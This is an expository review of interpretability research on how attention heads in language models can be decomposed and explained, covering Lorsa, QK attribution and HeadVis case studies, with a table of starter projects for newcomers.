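The team used GPT-4o to compare Lorsa with attention-output SAEs of the same size on Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each unit from examples, then tried to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. In 24 comparisons across the model's layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with 15 ties. Lorsa's units are thus about as interpretable as SAE features, and they also have attention patterns.

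In Llama-3.1-8B, the team examined how Lorsa heads carry numbers to the end of the prompt "36+62=". Three heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The heads for the second number respond to numbers from 55 to 99, numbers from 38 to 63, and numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62. SAE features for the same prompts followed very similar rules, so in this case an SAE would have revealed much of the same information. The team also found "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of whole tokens.

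Lorsa can be used to count how often behaviours involve several heads, but the published figures conflict. He and colleagues report in their main text that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. Their appendix gives a detailed count for Pythia-160M, based on the smallest number of original heads that together account for more than 90% of each Lorsa head's output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head, about a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. By that count, about half are spread out. The threshold is strict, however, since a Lorsa head that gets 88% of its output from one original head still counts as spread out.

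The count also depends on how finely Lorsa divides the layer. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that attention-output SAEs, MTCs and Lorsa all learn one-dimensional OV directions. These methods therefore split a behaviour such as copying, which moves many kinds of information, into many units. Each unit counts separately, even if a person would call them all one behaviour.

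Flexibility is a concern here too, since Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces. In one test, He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's QK circuits to those of the original heads, which in effect tied each unit to one original head's pattern. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. This small increase suggests that mixed or new patterns matter less than Anthropic's factor of 2 to 4 would imply. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the Lorsa test kept the number of active heads constant and measured the change in error, whereas Anthropic compared the number of active features at equal error.

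Most Lorsa heads and most attention-SAE features also remained inactive, despite the team's efforts to tune them. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that attention outputs have low rank, meaning they vary mainly within a small part of the available space. It also cautions that sparse dictionaries, including Lorsa, are useful for interpretation but do not directly test the superposition hypothesis.

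### Adding attention to circuit graphs

Reconstruction errors matter more in a circuit graph than in a single layer because they accumulate from layer to layer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, considered MTCs and attention-output SAEs for their graphs but used neither because the accumulated error came to dominate the results. They used residual-stream SAEs instead, accepting a risk that their account of the MLP layers would hold only for the prompt being studied. Three months earlier, Anthropic's team had generally preferred MTCs to attention-output SAEs and had considered using them in circuit analysis.

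OpenMOSS, the Fudan group behind Lorsa, continued with replacement layers. Its "Complete Replacement Models" replace attention with Lorsa and the MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse models that predict a layer's output from its input. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of the website Neuronpedia can now generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each Lorsa unit appears separately in the graph, with a list of the features that led it to attend from one token to another.

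These graphs make Lorsa a practical alternative to SAEs, but they don't establish that the original heads are in superposition. Anthropic's researchers have become more cautious on that point. In April 2025 Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition", but in May 2026 Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They hoped to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but clear from several together. Lorsa's "you" unit in Pythia-160M comes close, but a researcher could have found much of its behaviour by studying either of its two induction heads.

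## Why heads attend where they do, and where a newcomer can start

By April 2025 Anthropic's team thought the MTC gave it a practical way to study what information moves and where it goes. But Jermyn and colleagues wrote that "the core remaining problem is understanding why models attend where they do". MTCs and attention-output SAEs can't help with this, because they take the attention patterns as given.

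Often this matters little, because a researcher can guess the rule behind a pattern by looking at enough examples. It matters more for a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the options and copy its letter. Every letter is equally easy to copy, so all the interesting logic is in how the model picks which option to attend to.

### Taking an attention score apart

The attention score $S_{ij}$, which softmax turns into the pattern, is the dot product of a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the current token and a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ for a token it could attend to. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to explain the scores with a method they called QK diagonalization. One encoder turns the query into feature strengths $a_m(q_i)$, another turns the key into feature strengths $b_m(k_j)$, and each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number:

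$$\hat S_{ij} = \sum_m a_m(q_i)\, b_m(k_j)$$

Training pushes the resulting attention pattern towards the original head's pattern while keeping few features active. Ideally, each matched pair of features would give a readable reason for attending, such as "the current token is a surname" paired with "this token follows the same surname".

The results were poor. A head's score is already a sum of 64 or 128 products, one for each of its dimensions, so a decomposition is useful only if it needs far fewer. The team struggled to match the attention patterns faithfully with so few. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the scores, however many features were available. The other features were mostly inactive when the method covered a single head. When it covered a whole layer, half of them raised scores and half lowered them, with a net effect of about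 zero.

The induction features themselves were often interpretable. One handled surnames and another syllables in words beginning with C or K. The team had not worked on the method for long and couldn't rule out a training problem, but it suspected that no reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can reproduce a real attention pattern. Lorsa's need for full-size QK circuits also suggests this.

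Kamath and colleagues took a more direct route in July 2025. Their method, QK attribution, doesn't train a new model of the pattern but expands the score that the head actually computes. An SAE on the residual stream writes each token's vector $x_i$ as a constant $b$, a sum of feature directions $d_m$ weighted by their strengths $f_m(x_i)$, and a leftover error $e_i$. Putting this into the score for both tokens and multiplying out gives

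$$S_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_n \;+\; (\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e)$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature of the attending token with one feature of the attended token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion and separates the part fixed by the model's weights, $d_m^T W_Q^T W_K d_n$, from the feature strengths, which depend on the text. If the fixed part is 0.5 and the two features have strengths 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. A researcher can then rank the pairs by size.

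### What the method found

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, what year the Second World War ended. It chose B from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. An earlier attribution graph, which left out attention patterns, had shown only a direct link from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. QK attribution showed that the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. This feature interacted with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and also with the constant on the query side. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when a question calls for one. The team tested this account by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and the results supported it.

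The model attends to 1945 because something earlier marked it as correct. However, the team could not fully trace how that happened, because SAE reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

In a second case, when the model judges whether a banana is yellow, certain "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and "discordance heads" do so if they don't. The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The team found no clear evidence of the process one might expect, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. The QK circuit makes the comparison itself, so a method that takes attention patterns as given would miss the main step.

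QK attribution explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how the tokens' scores compare with each other. If a pair of features adds 5 to the score of every token, the pattern stays the same. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore need to explain why it didn't attend to another. Kamath and colleagues can compute the negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, which adds information that residual-stream features don't contain.

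It is also unclear how many pairs a typical explanation needs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plotted the fixed coefficients for one head and found them quite sparse, with one pair much stronger than any other. Kamath and colleagues found several independent interactions even in a simple case of induction on the name "Aunt Mary Sue", and called their account a "dramatic oversimplification". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), a study of GPT-2 Small, points out that attention may depend on a balance between pairs that raise the score and pairs that lower it. If so, a list of the largest pairs would describe that balance badly.

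Explaining attention patterns has not become routine. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes them in its circuit graphs, which therefore leave out any effect that features have on where heads attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) says that researchers lack tools for explaining these patterns. It introduces another method, which looks for small subspaces where queries and keys align, and uses it to find subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding.

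### Three heads seen across ordinary text

QK attribution explains one instance of attention at a time. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, released in May 2026, to show what a head does across a large sample of text. They used it to examine several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that Anthropic had previously studied on narrow tasks.

One was an early-layer head known for helping the model measure the width of a line of text. It attends from one newline to an earlier one, but also between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". When the team plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, the three behaviours formed separate clusters, which is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. But the team's description of the year behaviour, the simplest of the three,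 was incomplete. When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor QK attribution had revealed.

For the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, the same plots instead showed one continuous cloud. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In every case the team examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant, whether an answer, a sentiment label or something in a dialogue. Different features marked the content in each case, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. The team's best guess is that the head is monosemantic, with one very general job, but they were not fully convinced, partly because they had no description precise enough to test.

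For a third head, the team did find a testable rule, which is that the head attends from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. The team generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But the rule fitted many of the head's ordinary examples poorly. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features onto that "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

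The line-width head does several unrelated jobs, so it is too large a unit. The answer-selection head may be the right size, but Lorsa or an MTC would split its copying into many pieces. The third head is hard to read from tokens alone because it responds to features that another head wrote. Attention superposition isn't needed to explain any of these difficulties, although Luger and colleagues don't rule it out for the first two heads. A single head is still a useful place to start, but a label based on one task may not describe what the head does elsewhere. The team chose these heads as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each difficulty is.

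In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire, split a model's weight matrices into simple components instead of choosing heads as units. Each component can extend across every head in a layer. Training favours components of which only a few are necessary on any input, while the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. In one layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the team found 15 active query components and 48 active key components, none confined to a single head. One query-key pair makes heads attend to recent tokens. When the team removed its query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Another query component, which helps detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", is mainly in two heads. This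 is strong evidence that heads share behaviours, but it isn't yet evidence of superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve that word for layers with more computations than the heads that share them, and say this "might not happen in general". The recent-token behaviour is also easy to see in one head alone, so it isn't the hidden shared behaviour that Luger and colleagues hoped to find.

### First projects

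Anthropic's published advice to newcomers gives little guidance on which problem to choose. In the April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Sam Zimmerman advised engineers to learn machine-learning fundamentals and the habits of basic science, and academics to practise writing clean code, for example by contributing to open-source projects. Outside its lists of skills and resources, the note doesn't mention attention. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the note is general career advice, and the same team named attention patterns as its core remaining problem that month.

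The open problems in Anthropic's January 2024 update are more useful, and researchers have since taken up the two that concern attention in real models. One was to find surprising uses of attention, and the concordance heads are a good example. The other was to describe even very simple attention circuits completely, stating what the QK circuit selects, what the OV circuit copies and what results. Luger and colleagues came close with a head that helps with rhyme. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because both lines end in an "ee" sound, and then copies the line break. The cutoff at 1986 remains unexplained, so even a simple behaviour can be far from completely described.

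The update also suggested toy models, including an attention-only model whose task needs more working memory than the residual stream can naively hold, and a model with superposition across layers. Jermyn and colleagues later looked for cross-layer features in a trained model instead. Luger and colleagues would also like a confirmed example from a real model before anyone builds another toy model of attention superposition, because it isn't clear that the existing ones capture anything that real heads do.

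A newcomer can now do much of this work with free tools. HeadVis has an online demo covering every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open Google model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* hosts the circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs show the contributing features for Lorsa units, both individually and in pairs. OpenMOSS has released code for training Lorsa and trained Lorsa weights for Qwen3-1.7B. The projects below are small enough to begin with, and the work on attention-output SAEs also started as a two-week sprint.

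| Question | Model | Tool | Result that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some head use attention in an unexpected way? | Gemma 3 1B | HeadVis | A rule that predicts attention in new sentences and fits most ordinary examples |
| Do the listed feature pairs really cause the attention? | Qwen3-1.7B | Neuronpedia's graphs | Attention falls when an edit removes a listed feature, but not after similar edits that leave it in place |
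| How often do heads follow "attend to A if present, otherwise B"? | Gemma 3 1B | HeadVis and a short script | A count of heads for which B, named in advance, gains the attention when A is gone |
| Can separate heads take over the jobs of one polysemantic head? | Gemma 3 1B | HeadVis and a small training run | Single-purpose heads that together reproduce the original output |
| How much sharing does Lorsa report when heads share nothing? | A hand-built attention layer | OpenMOSS's code | A baseline for the Pythia-160M figures |

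The search for an unexpected use is the easiest to begin. Luger and colleagues say that a few hours of browsing is often enough to find a head that illustrates one of the open problems, and early layers are the most readable. The public version of HeadVis doesn't let users enter their own sentences, so a newcomer needs a script that runs Gemma on test sentences. The result should meet both conditions in the table. The rule about places and outsiders met the first condition with 98% but did badly on the second.

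For the second project, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* shows how little is needed to get started. It multiplies SAE features through each head's weights to make a table of about 16,000 by 16,000 query-key pairs, leaving out position and the MLP layer. A large entry shows only that two features would interact if both were present. Neuronpedia's lists are more informative because they apply to a particular prompt, but a pair that contributes a lot to the attention score may still have little effect after softmax. A careful report of listed pairs that turn out not to matter would also be useful.

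The third project takes up a question that Luger and colleagues left open. When A disappears, its share of the attention must go to other tokens, so finding that one of them gained attention proves nothing. The researcher therefore has to name B beforehand.

Luger and colleagues would also like to see someone split a polysemantic head. The new heads should reproduce the original's output on ordinary text as well as on examples of the chosen behaviours. Otherwise the split may have left out behaviours the researcher hadn't noticed.

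About half of Lorsa's units in Pythia-160M looked shared across heads, but Lorsa itself may have created some of that sharing. Nobody can tell how much without the Lorsa baseline, which would apply the same count to a layer whose heads are known to work separately. If a tenth of the units in that layer looked shared, the Pythia figure would still suggest real sharing, but if half did, the figure would be only weak evidence for it.

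A more ambitious project is to look for a confirmed example of attention superposition. Lorsa units in Qwen3-1.7B that draw on several heads are natural candidates, but a researcher would have to show that the behaviour is hard to recognise in any of those heads alone. In February 2024, OpenMOSS announced "an example of Attention Superposition in the wild" in a transformer that plays the board game Othello. A newcomer could start by checking whether that example meets the stricter standard, since the Othello model is a much simpler setting than a language model.
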